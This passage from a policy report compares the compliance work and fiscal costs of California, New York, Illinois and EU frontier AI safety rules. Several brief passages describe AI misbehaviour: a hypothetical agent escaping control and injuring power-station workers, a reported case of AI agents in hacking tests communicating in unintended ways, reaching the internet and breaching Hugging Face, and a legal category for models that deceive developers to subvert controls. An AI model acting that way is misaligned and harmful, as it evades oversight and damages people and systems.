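| Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Most gave some explanation; xAI gave none | Partly met |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | No state channel; EU law had required incident reports since August 2025 | New in the United States |
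| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months | No comparable public practice | New |

The evidence is most detailed on changes to frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and checked whether each company's own announcement or list of changes disclosed each material change. Companies had published some explanation for eight of the revisions. In those eight, they did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes and did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. Zhu was the only human coder and relied on Claude models for the first pass and the checks, but the totals changed by only a few points when other models repeated the coding on a sample.

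Zhu found no explanation for any of xAI's four revisions. The June 2026 revision made 44 material changes after SB 53 took effect. That is not necessarily a breach, because the law does not define a "material modification" and Zhu's definition is narrower, applying to single commitments. Still, explaining changes is new work for xAI. It may add little for the other developers, since SB 53 requires a justification but not a list of every change.

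Public documents are poor evidence of whether companies already perform the last two duties in the table, because companies can do this work in private. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, a review of 13 organizations, notes that developers increasingly share information privately. A company that already logs its incidents and reviews its internal models needs only to adapt its records and meet the deadlines, while another might have to build the whole process. Outsiders cannot tell which position a company is in.

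### Why the cost differs between developers

A developer with a thorough framework could meet much of SB 53 by editing that document. Its lawyers had to match existing passages to the law's list of topics and fill the gaps. A developer with a thin framework first had to decide matters such as who may stop a release and which test results count as dangerous, which takes time from engineers and executives as well as lawyers. The law firm ZwillGen warned developers that SB 53 "may require an overhaul" of their existing policies, and that published safety protocols and model cards might need more specific content.

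Yet converting a thin framework can cost little if the authorities accept a thin result. By Zhu's count, xAI made only nine material changes between its August 2025 framework and the version it published two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI may still have discussed the changes at length internally, but an overhaul seems unlikely given how few there were.

Companies have also published brief disclosures under other laws. For AB 2013, a California law on training data, OpenAI posted a short, general description and Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). The EU requires a public summary of training data too. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that Google had used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and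 Mistral had written separate summaries for models in the same family. The same duty can evidently take some companies much more work than others. As California puts SB 53 into practice, one of its choices is how detailed frameworks should be, according to Singer and colleagues in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

A thorough framework probably reduces the set-up cost of complying with SB 53 but increases the recurring cost, because more commitments mean more text that can go out of date. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, and 33 from a Google DeepMind framework of the same year. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and revised its compliance framework three times between March and July, partly to keep the two consistent. The company must publish a justification whenever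 such a revision materially changes the framework that SB 53 requires.

### Voluntary practice as a baseline

The simplest baseline is what a developer published just before the law took effect, but it understates the law's cost if the developer would otherwise have published less.

Voluntary disclosure seems to have declined in some areas. Average scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of developers' openness, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Part of the fall comes from a change in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several of the 100 indicators harder to meet and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. Companies were also most secretive about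 training data and computing power, which SB 53 does not require them to disclose. The index is a reason to doubt that openness lasts without a law, but it cannot show how fast safety documents would have deteriorated without one.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in Zhu's data, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. Commercial pressure is one likely cause of the weakening. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded on safety must satisfy investors to stay at the frontier.

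SB 53 does not stop this weakening. In revisions before 2026, 78 percent of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72 percent afterward, a difference too small to credit to the law. A developer must keep a framework and follow it, but may relax its contents if it publishes a reason. The baseline correction should therefore cover documents that a company would have stopped producing or cut back below the legal minimum without the law. It should not cover every promise in the 2025 versions, because the law never required companies to keep those promises permanently.

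Anticipation of the laws also distorts the baseline. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs between February 3 and 10, 2025, just before or during the AI summit in Paris, which was the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. SB 53 became law seven months later, so it is very unlikely to have prompted them. But the frameworks were not purely voluntary, because governments had brokered the Seoul pledge and the EU's AI Act was already law. The early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are better evidence of what a developer does unprompted. Anthropic's December 2025 framework is not evidence of this, because it was written for compliance.

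Company practice also influenced legislation. CSIS observes that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. This resemblance is evidence of a low compliance cost if legislators copied what companies already did, but it hides part of the cost if companies wrote their documents because they expected legislators to require them. Comparing the texts cannot show which happened, and the dates help only with the earliest and latest documents.

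For SB 53, the problem is smaller than it looks because the EU's duties came first. If a developer started assessing a risk in early 2025 because it expected European law to require this, the work counts toward the cost of the European law and is part of California's baseline. In July 2025, CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". If so, the EU's rules probably caused much of the new work on risk assessment, and companies that followed them had less left to do for California.

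SB 53 requires developers to publish a version of their framework. Under the Code, they give the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish only a summary, and only in limited circumstances. A company that has already written its framework for the EU must therefore still decide what to redact and check that the public text is not misleading.

This checking takes more effort once a document is legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. The company had tried to clarify its intention in the model's safety report. It had written the framework in April 2025, when an unclear sentence could damage its reputation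 but not lead to a fine under SB 53. A lawyer now needs to review every such sentence, and someone must check each new model against it before release.

A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. In June 2026 xAI removed a numerical limit on how often its models may give dishonest answers in a test, and replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk. Its motive is unknown, and such changes also happened before any law applied. But vaguer promises are easier to keep and cheaper to review, so over time the extra legal work may shrink and the documents may become less useful.

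In at least one case, regulation appears to have reduced a company's voluntary work. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU's Code require a yearly review. The saving is probably small, but a full estimate of compliance costs should subtract it.

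An invented example shows how much these corrections can matter. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 hours a year on the documents SB 53 requires, and was already spending 700 hours a year on them in December 2025.

| Step in the calculation | Change | Cost of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with practice in December 2025 | | 300 hours |
| Remove from the baseline work done only in expectation of SB 53 | +150 | 450 hours |
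| Remove work that the developer would have stopped doing in 2026 | +100 | 550 hours |
| Add legal review of binding statements | +150 | 700 hours |
| Subtract voluntary reviews that the developer no longer holds | −50 | 650 hours |

The final figure is more than twice the first, although the developer and the law are the same. If EU law would have required the 150 hours of anticipatory work and the 100 hours of lapsed work anyway, those hours go back into the baseline, and the work attributable to SB 53 falls to 400 hours. It stays at 650 hours for a developer that does not offer its models in Europe.

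## What each further law adds, duty by duty

A large frontier developer that complies with SB 53 already has a frontier AI framework, a transparency report for each new model, regular summaries of risk from internal use, a procedure for reporting incidents and an internal channel for whistleblowers. New York requires four of those five in nearly the same words and adds an ownership statement and a fee. Illinois adds an audit, and the EU requires two long confidential reports.

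The table below takes the laws in that order and sorts each duty by how well the developer's existing documents meet it. "Reuse" means a document needs no rewriting, even if the developer must send a copy to another agency. "Adapt" means its content, format or timing must change. "New" means existing documents supply little of what the law requires. The state entries come from the texts of the three laws: for California, AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); for New York, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and for Illinois, the act published by the General Assembly. The EU entries assume that the developer follows the Code of Practice.

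| Duty | New York, after California | Illinois, after California and New York | EU, after all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Reuse, if detailed | Reuse (from 2028) | Adapt: more risks, risk tiers set in advance |
| Report on a new model | Reuse | Adapt: machine-readable summaries | New: confidential report justifying the release |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Reuse, filed separately | Reuse, filed separately | No separate duty |
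| Incident report | Adapt: 72 hours | Reuse, sent to two recipients | New: wider definition, own form, follow-up reports |
| Whistleblower process | No duty | Adapt: new notice and recipients | Adapt: cover disclosures to EU authorities |
| Ownership statement | New | Adapt: renewed yearly | No duty |
| Independent audit | No duty | New (from 2028) | No yearly audit |
| Fee | New | New | No duty |
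| Count | 3 reuse, 1 adapt, 2 new | 3 reuse, 3 adapt, 2 new | 0 reuse, 2 adapt, 2 new |

The three further laws together impose 18 duties. The developer can meet six with what it already has, must adapt existing work for another six, and must start from scratch on the other six. These counts only roughly measure the work involved, since paying a fee and undergoing an audit each count as one new duty.

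### New York after California

New York's framework must cover the same ten topics as California's, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased models. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks identical. Neither comparison discusses the words "in detail". That phrase should make no difference to a developer with a thorough framework, but New York's attorney general could use it against a company that satisfied California with a thin one.

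The transparency report needs no change. Both states require the same seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and the same four summaries of a large developer's risk assessments. Both accept a system card that contains this information.

The two states also require the same content in summaries of risk from internal use, but developers must send New York's new office its own copy. California lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by giving written notice, whereas in New York the office has to agree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to consider negotiating a less frequent schedule. Keeping the same dates in both states would matter as much, because a developer with two schedules might have to write two different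 summaries.

The main change for incident reporting is the deadline. The two states define a critical safety incident in the same words, and their reporting forms must both include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

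A company that planned for a 15-day deadline can wait for its usual meetings. To meet New York's 72-hour deadline, it needs people who can recognize an incident and approve a report over a weekend. Davis Wright Tremaine recommends procedures for quickly distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident. New York does not require a finished investigation within the 72 hours. The report can be a few paragraphs long, and the developer may amend it later.

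California has no equivalent of New York's ownership statement. A large developer must have one on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The statement lists the company's trading names, its New York offices, three contacts and its main owners. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only holders of 50 percent or more. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did so in the previous five years. A private laboratory may therefore have to refile after a large funding round, while Google, Meta and Microsoft should rarely have much to update.

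The developer must also pay a share of the new office's costs. KPMG's comparison chart shows neither a fee nor an ownership statement for New York, but section 1428 of the enacted law requires both. A company that relied on the chart could face a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing.

### Illinois after New York

Illinois uses California's wording for the framework and lists the same ten topics, so a framework written for California also satisfies Illinois. The developer can send its summaries of internal risk unchanged to the state's emergency management agency. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York, but must go to both that agency and the attorney general. In Illinois, the only trigger for the deadline is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer that had read New York's law as letting it wait for a formal determination would need to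 start counting earlier.

Some existing documents need changes. The risk summaries in a transparency report must be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not define the format further. Once a company has built a template, producing this version for each model should be a small task. The ownership statement must contain the same information as New York's, but it is due every year and must list the developer's Illinois offices.

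The whistleblower process needs a new notice that explains employees' rights under Illinois law and includes the Illinois authorities among the bodies they may contact. The internal channel is hardly new, because the developer in this comparison already built one for California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced internal whistleblower reporting among the features that Illinois adds, and KPMG's chart shows monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors as Illinois requirements only, but SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel with those updates and reports. Illinois does add to what New York requires, since New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

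The audit is the only large addition. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, no financial interest in the developer, and access to unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must assess the company's internal controls, explain any material deviations and describe the evidence examined. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

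Besides the auditor's fee, the annual audit creates work for the company's own staff. They must collect evidence that the company followed each commitment in its framework, answer the auditor's questions and decide what to redact. Under SB 53, a developer can keep such evidence informally until someone asks for it, but an annual audit makes that risky. The act's audit requirement does not cover incident reporting or the whistleblower process, because those are in other sections.

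### The EU after the states

A framework written for the three states needs substantial additions for Europe. According to CSET, the Code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk in advance and decide which ones they will accept. The states require developers to describe their thresholds but don't specify what form those thresholds must take. The EU framework must also cover risks that the state laws omit, such as harmful manipulation. A model framework that METR (2025) marked up against the Code has separate sections on allocating resources, promoting a healthy risk culture and keeping records, which the states don't list as topics.

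The EU's report on a new model differs more from its state counterpart. The states require a developer to summarize its risk assessments and their results, while the EU also requires it to justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and document the analysis behind that conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer must send the report to the authorities before release and update it as risks change. The test results can come from the same experiments as the system card, but someone must write the justification and check that the confidential report agrees with the public card, since all three states prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

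Europe's incident reporting is also broader. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists severe harm to mental health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major cybersecurity breaches among the reportable events. A theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, is therefore reportable in Europe even if nobody is hurt. The states require a death or bodily injury before such a theft counts as a critical safety incident.

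The European Commission published its own template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the Code asks for the chain of events, the people affected, the model's role, corrective measures and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. Both duties take time even in a year without incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because such information is easily lost or overwritten.

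Adapting the whistleblower process takes less work. Signatories are expected to remind employees of the company's whistleblower policy and to promise not to retaliate against those who take concerns about systemic risk to oversight authorities. A company can cover this by adding a few paragraphs to an existing policy. The EU requires no ownership statement, but Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold.

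The table lists the EU last, but a company that has followed the Code since August 2025 did much of this work before SB 53 took effect.

### Releasing one model

Suppose a large developer releases a new model in the United States and Europe in March 2028, when all the state duties are in force. It tests the model once, choosing tests that cover the EU's longer list of risks. Before release, it sends its confidential report to the European AI Office. It must also have a current ownership statement and no unpaid fees in New York and Illinois, but the new model does not require another statement or fee.

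On the day of release, the developer publishes a system card. If the card contains the seven basic facts and the four risk summaries, it satisfies California, New York and Illinois. The developer also posts a machine-readable version of the summaries for Illinois. Employees' use of the model will provide material for the next internal-risk summaries, and the Illinois auditor will review the card later in the year.

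California's law alone would require the card. New York adds no document to the release, Illinois adds a second format for part of the card, and the EU adds a long report and a short notice about computing power. The EU sets the schedule because its report has to be ready before release, while the states accept a card published at release.

Each state requires a new transparency report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, and lets the developer explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial, so one definition can serve all three. The Code instead applies to a "significant" update, so some updates might need a new risk assessment for Europe but no new transparency report for the states. A developer that wanted a single procedure would have to apply the broader test to every update and would do some unnecessary work.

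The developer must also keep its records for the longest period that applies. The states require it to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, while the Code requires it to keep records of risk management for at least ten, according to the Future of Life Institute. Illinois requires it to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and five years afterward, which could exceed ten years.

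### Reporting one incident

Suppose the developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday in 2028 that an agent running on its model has escaped its control, irreversibly damaged a power station's control systems and injured three workers. This is a critical safety incident in all three states because a loss of control has caused bodily injury. It is also a serious incident in the EU if it falls within the EU's jurisdiction.

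| Deadline | Recipient | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m., if people are still in imminent danger | Police or another suitable public authority | Warning, required by all three states |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | First report, using the Commission's template |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, reasons, short description |
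| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Illinois emergency management agency | Same content |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Illinois attorney general | Same content |
| 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services | Same content |
| Every four weeks until resolved | European AI Office | Update |
| Within 60 days after resolution | European AI Office | Final report |

California's 15-day deadline hardly matters to a developer that must also file in New York and Illinois within 72 hours. The developer can send California the same statement on Thursday and amend it later if necessary, though it still has to file separately in each state. One warning on Tuesday could serve all three states, since each law requires a report to an appropriate authority, but not necessarily one of that state's own.

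If the company needs ten weeks to resolve the incident, it sends the AI Office a first report, two updates and a final report. The warning and four state filings bring the total to nine submissions. The company would have made two under California's law alone. New York adds one, Illinois two and the EU four. The state filings repeat one short statement, so the EU's reports account for most of the writing.

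Europe's two-day deadline applies to incidents that affect critical infrastructure, while companies may have up to 15 days to report other serious incidents. If the agent had injured someone without damaging the power station, New York and Illinois could have had the earliest deadlines. A company with a two-day procedure for Europe still needs to extend it to these other incidents, but it does not have to set up a new rapid-response team for New York.

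Many real incidents will probably trigger fewer of these duties. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes the episode as evidence that internal models can already cause harm. The hack caused no injury or catastrophic loss, so the only state category it might fit is the one for models that deceive their developers to subvert the developers' controls. That category requires materially greater catastrophic risk and excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The EU's definition covers serious cyberattacks even when no one is injured, though a company might dispute whether it reaches a model still in testing. Because the states' thresholds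 are so high, most of the cost of their deadlines is likely to come from staying prepared to report.

### Clauses that accept a federal standard

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes how the three states' clauses on equivalent federal standards work. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. If a developer then declares that it will follow the designated standard, complying with that standard counts as complying with the state rule, and violating it also violates state law.

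The clauses in California and New York apply only to incident reports, so the requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries would continue. The Illinois clause also covers the framework and the audit, but its conditions are harder to meet. To qualify, the federal standard must require independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, although Illinois's own audit does not cover incident reporting. A federal law that only copied the Illinois audit might therefore not qualify, unless the agency interpreted the condition generously.

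No state appears to have designated a standard yet. Morrison Foerster treats designation as a future step, the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and Congress has not enacted a frontier law that could qualify. The Illinois agency must designate at least one standard, but this duty has little effect until one meets the conditions. The California and New York agencies may choose whether to designate one.

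In the power-station example, if Congress required one federal incident report and left the state laws in place, the developer would send five reports in the United States, one federal and four to state officials, apart from the emergency warning. If all three states then used their clauses to designate the federal rule, the developer would send only the federal report and a copy to New York, whose law requires one at the same time. That would eliminate three copies of a short document. Having one definition and one deadline would be a larger benefit, provided that state officials did not add their own guidance.

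Such a rule would not affect the quarterly summaries that developers send to California and New York, or New York's ownership statement and fee. Morrison Foerster also suggests that the clauses make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaces the state laws. If so, the clauses could remove some duplicate incident reports while helping the other state duties survive.

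None of the clauses lets a developer satisfy one state's law by filing in another. They refer only to federal standards, so neither California's law nor the EU's Code can qualify, however similar its requirements. In all three states, the duties also apply in addition to those under other laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have limited liability for developers that published safety documents, and would have treated a commitment to follow the EU's safety requirements as meeting the publication duty. SB 315 has no equivalent provision.

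A shared filing system might achieve some of the same saving. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's office can already pass reports to other government bodies. Even if states shared reports, a developer would still have to file in each one, but the statutes let each agency set up its own reporting mechanism. If the agencies chose the same one, a developer could probably upload a report once and submit it to all of them.

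### Small differences and copied text

Lawyers describe the same three statutes very differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois adds to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model for the states, and KPMG suggests that the requirements could become a de facto national standard.

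From 2028, a developer on the standard schedule makes 16 submissions to state officials in a year when New York's ownership statement is due and no incident occurs. California receives four internal-risk summaries. New York receives four summaries and an ownership statement. Illinois receives four summaries, an ownership statement and two copies of the audit report. California's law alone would require four submissions. But the 16 submissions contain only seven different documents: four summaries, two versions of the ownership statement and one audit report.

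Small differences between laws therefore do add up for filings. A fourth state that copied New York's law would add four more summaries, another ownership statement and another fee, and CSIS notes similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But sending an existing summary to another agency takes little time compared with assessing the risks it describes. When a second law copies the text of the first, it adds little work on the documents that need technical staff, and the same would be true of a fourth or fifth.

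Even if one state copies another's law, the duties may diverge later, because different officials will interpret the text. New York's office can require further information after incidents, or ask developers to submit their frameworks directly. If California's legislature raised its computing threshold and New York's did not, a developer could need a transparency report for a model in New York but not in California. A company's lawyers have to watch for such changes even in years when none occur, and that work grows with each additional state.

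As the texts now stand, though, most of the added work comes from the Illinois audit and the EU's confidential reporting. Federal preemption would not affect the EU's rules, and it might not remove the audit either, since the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint both include one. A national law along those lines would spare developers the repeated summaries and ownership statements but keep the most demanding duty that any state has added to those in California's law.

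## What legislative fiscal analyses count

Comparing legal texts shows which tasks each law adds, but not what those tasks cost. Official dollar figures for California's SB 53 appear in its fiscal analyses, which legislative staff write to tell lawmakers how much a bill will cost the government. The figures cover prosecutors, contractors and courtrooms, but not developers' costs, because a legislature can decide whether the state can afford a bill without knowing what companies will spend on it.

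### The estimate for SB 53

The main source is the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on August 20, 2025. It covers the July version of the bill and has five entries.

| Public body | Estimated cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year | Receive and review incident reports, publish yearly reports, investigate and enforce |
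| Government Operations Agency | $2.5 million in total | Run the CalCompute consortium until January 2027 |
| University of California | Unknown, potentially significant | Operate CalCompute, if the university hosts it |
| Labor Commissioner | Unknown, potentially significant | Enforce the whistleblower protections |
| Courts | Unknown; about $1,000 for each hour of courtroom time | Hear enforcement and whistleblower cases |

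The Department of Justice wanted eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and some outside consultants. It told the committee that it could not do the work within its existing budget. The first-year figure is about half the later ones, presumably because the law would apply for only the second half of that fiscal year.

The largest single figure, $2.5 million, would pay for a group to plan CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and has nothing to do with disclosure. CalCompute itself would go ahead only if the legislature funded it separately. The Government Operations Agency gave the committee no breakdown of the $2.5 million, and the committee's own estimate ran from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. Adding the $2.5 million to the first-year Justice figure gives $3.6 million. About 70 percent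 of that total is for CalCompute, so it would be a mistake to read it as the cost of SB 53's safety rules.

The committee's analysts listed the bill's duties for developers, including the yearly audit, but estimated only costs that would come out of public funds. Beyond the state's own departments, they considered only local governments. They had to state whether the bill would impose local costs that the state must reimburse, and they answered that it would not.

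A low figure in a fiscal analysis is therefore not evidence of a low compliance cost. If a bill required every developer to buy a $50 million audit and keep the results private, its fiscal effect would be close to zero because officials would have nothing to review. A bill that required a one-page form from every business in California would cost the state a great deal, even though each business would spend very little.

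### What changed after August

The amendments of September 5, 2025 dropped the audits, moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, and sent that office the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. Most of these changes should have reduced the Department of Justice's work, but the incident reports and risk summaries created work for the Office of Emergency Services, which the August estimate had not mentioned.

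The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill for the Assembly's floor vote, repeated the August fiscal estimate. So did the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which Senate staff completed after the Assembly passed the bill on September 12. The Senate analysis's opening summary assigns incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but its fiscal section still has the Department of Justice setting up the reporting system and reviewing the reports. Legislators therefore cast their final votes with an estimate for an earlier version of the bill.

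The Assembly analysts described the amended bill's approach as "extremely light-touch" but offered no calculation to support that. The burden on developers otherwise appears in their document only in the letters from supporters and opponents.

Six months later, the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on March 5, included the missing cost: the governor's request for two positions and $618,000 a year at the Office of Emergency Services. Committee staff noted the administration's explanation that late amendments had kept this cost out of the earlier analysis. This request and a larger one for the Department of Justice both appear unchanged in the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the budget at the end of June, according to StateScoop's *Digital identity, IT modernization and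 procurement feature in California’s new budget* (2026).

| Agency | August 2025 estimate, full year | Budget for 2026–27 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $2.0 million, 8 positions | $2.2 million, 8 positions | $2.1 million |
| Office of Emergency Services | None | $618,000, 2 positions | $618,000 |
| Total | $2.0 million, 8 positions | $2.8 million, 10 positions | $2.7 million |

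California's ongoing cost is about 36 percent higher than the estimate legislators had when they voted, mostly because of the Office of Emergency Services, but it is a tiny share of the state's $351.7 billion budget.

Oddly, the Department of Justice kept all eight positions after it lost responsibility for the incident reports and audit summaries. Perhaps enforcement was always most of the job, so moving the paperwork would save little, or perhaps nobody recalculated the staffing. The Senate committee's staff found the request "roughly consistent" with the earlier estimate, which fits either explanation.

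The two positions at the Office of Emergency Services are weak evidence of how many filings the state expects. If five to ten large frontier developers each send four summaries a year, the office will receive 20 to 40. Its staff must also handle incident reports from developers and the public, and write a yearly report to the legislature, first due by January 1, 2027. Two people could manage that only if incidents are rare and the documents fairly short. But the time it takes to read a summary is a poor guide to the time it took to produce, because a five-page summary may require thousands of hours of testing or only an afternoon's work by someone in the legal department.

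The Assembly's list of spending for the Government Operations Agency has no entry for CalCompute, though the money could come from another part of the budget. The consortium's report, due on the same date, must include an estimate of what the cluster would cost the state to build and maintain, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack. That estimate could be far larger than any other figure here, but it will be a cost of public computing and does not belong in a total of disclosure costs.

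### New York's assessment

In New York, a bill's sponsor describes its fiscal implications for state and local governments in a memorandum. In Illinois, the Fiscal Note Act provides for an estimate of the change in state spending or revenue, usually from the agency that would do the work. Like California's analyses, both are limited to government finances. An Illinois fiscal note on SB 315, for instance, is meant to cover what the state's emergency management agency will spend, but not what developers will pay their auditors.

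In these two states the figures are even harder to interpret, because developers pay for the government's work as well as their own. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, directs the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law. The charge covers "all direct and indirect costs", so it can presumably include part of the department's rent and computer systems as well as the new office's salaries. The department already funds most of its supervision of banks and insurers in a similar way.

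A fiscal analysis can therefore show a lower cost for the state law that costs developers more. Suppose that California and New York each spent $5 million a year on oversight. California's analysis would show a $5 million cost to the state, none of which developers would pay. In New York, developers would pay the full $5 million in fees, which would offset the spending, so the analysis could show no net cost to the state.

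Omaar counts this difference in funding against New York's law, although the assessment only moves the cost of oversight from taxpayers to developers.

The Act does not set the size of each developer's share. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a statement from the day the governor signed the original bill, quotes no amount for the fees on developers that the sponsors said would fund the office. Omaar writes that the state will divide the cost according to the developers' size. That is a natural reading of "pro rata", which means in proportion, but the subsection that creates the assessment does not specify in proportion to what, and it sets no maximum.

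The choice of measure could matter more to an individual company than the size of the office's budget. The next table divides a hypothetical $5 million budget among five invented developers in three ways. The second uses the whole corporate group's revenue, and the third uses the number of frontier models each company offers in New York.

| Invented developer | Group revenue | Frontier models | Equal shares | By revenue | By models |
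|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | 2 | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| B | $300 billion | 3 | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| C | $200 billion | 4 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| D | $50 billion | 6 | $1.0 million | $0.25 million | $1.5 million |
| E | $50 billion | 5 | $1.0 million | $0.25 million | $1.25 million |

Developer D pays six times as much under the last rule as under the second. Equal shares would be hardest on a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold. A fee of $1 million is 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue, but 0.00025 percent of $400 billion. A fee based on revenue would avoid that problem, though it would charge a technology conglomerate for sales unrelated to frontier models.

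Whatever the formula, large frontier developers will also cover the cost of reviewing incident reports from smaller developers and the public.

California's budget allows a rough estimate of New York's fees. California now plans to spend about $2.7 million a year across its two agencies. If New York's office cost the same, the average fee would be roughly $540,000 with five large developers and $270,000 with ten. That may be too high, because most of California's money goes to its Department of Justice. In New York the attorney general brings the lawsuits, and the cost of suing a developer may not count as "administering" the law. If New York's office cost only as much as California's Office of Emergency Services, the average fee would be about $124,000 with five developers and $62,000 with ten. That may be too low, because New York's office must also collect ownership statements and calculate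 the fees, and it can write new rules.

An average fee of between $60,000 and $550,000 a year seems plausible for an office on California's scale. The department could build a much bigger office, since it has less reason to economize than a California agency that must compete for general tax revenue. But the companies paying the fees will have good reason to complain if the office grows.

Even the low end of that range probably exceeds the cost of the filings that New York copied from California. Sending a finished risk summary to a second agency might take an hour or two. The agency still needs somebody qualified to read it, and under an assessment the developer pays that person's salary. If Illinois and a fourth state each ran a similar office, a developer could be paying three teams to review the same four summaries. Shared reviews between states or a federal law that closed the state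 offices would reduce this duplication.

### Procedures that do estimate private costs

Some official procedures do require an estimate of what companies will spend. In California, an agency must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment before adopting a major regulation, defined as one with an economic impact of more than $50 million on the state's businesses and residents in any 12-month period. The assessment covers costs to businesses, expected benefits, and effects on jobs and investment, and the state's Department of Finance comments on it. California's privacy agency prepared one for its own rules.

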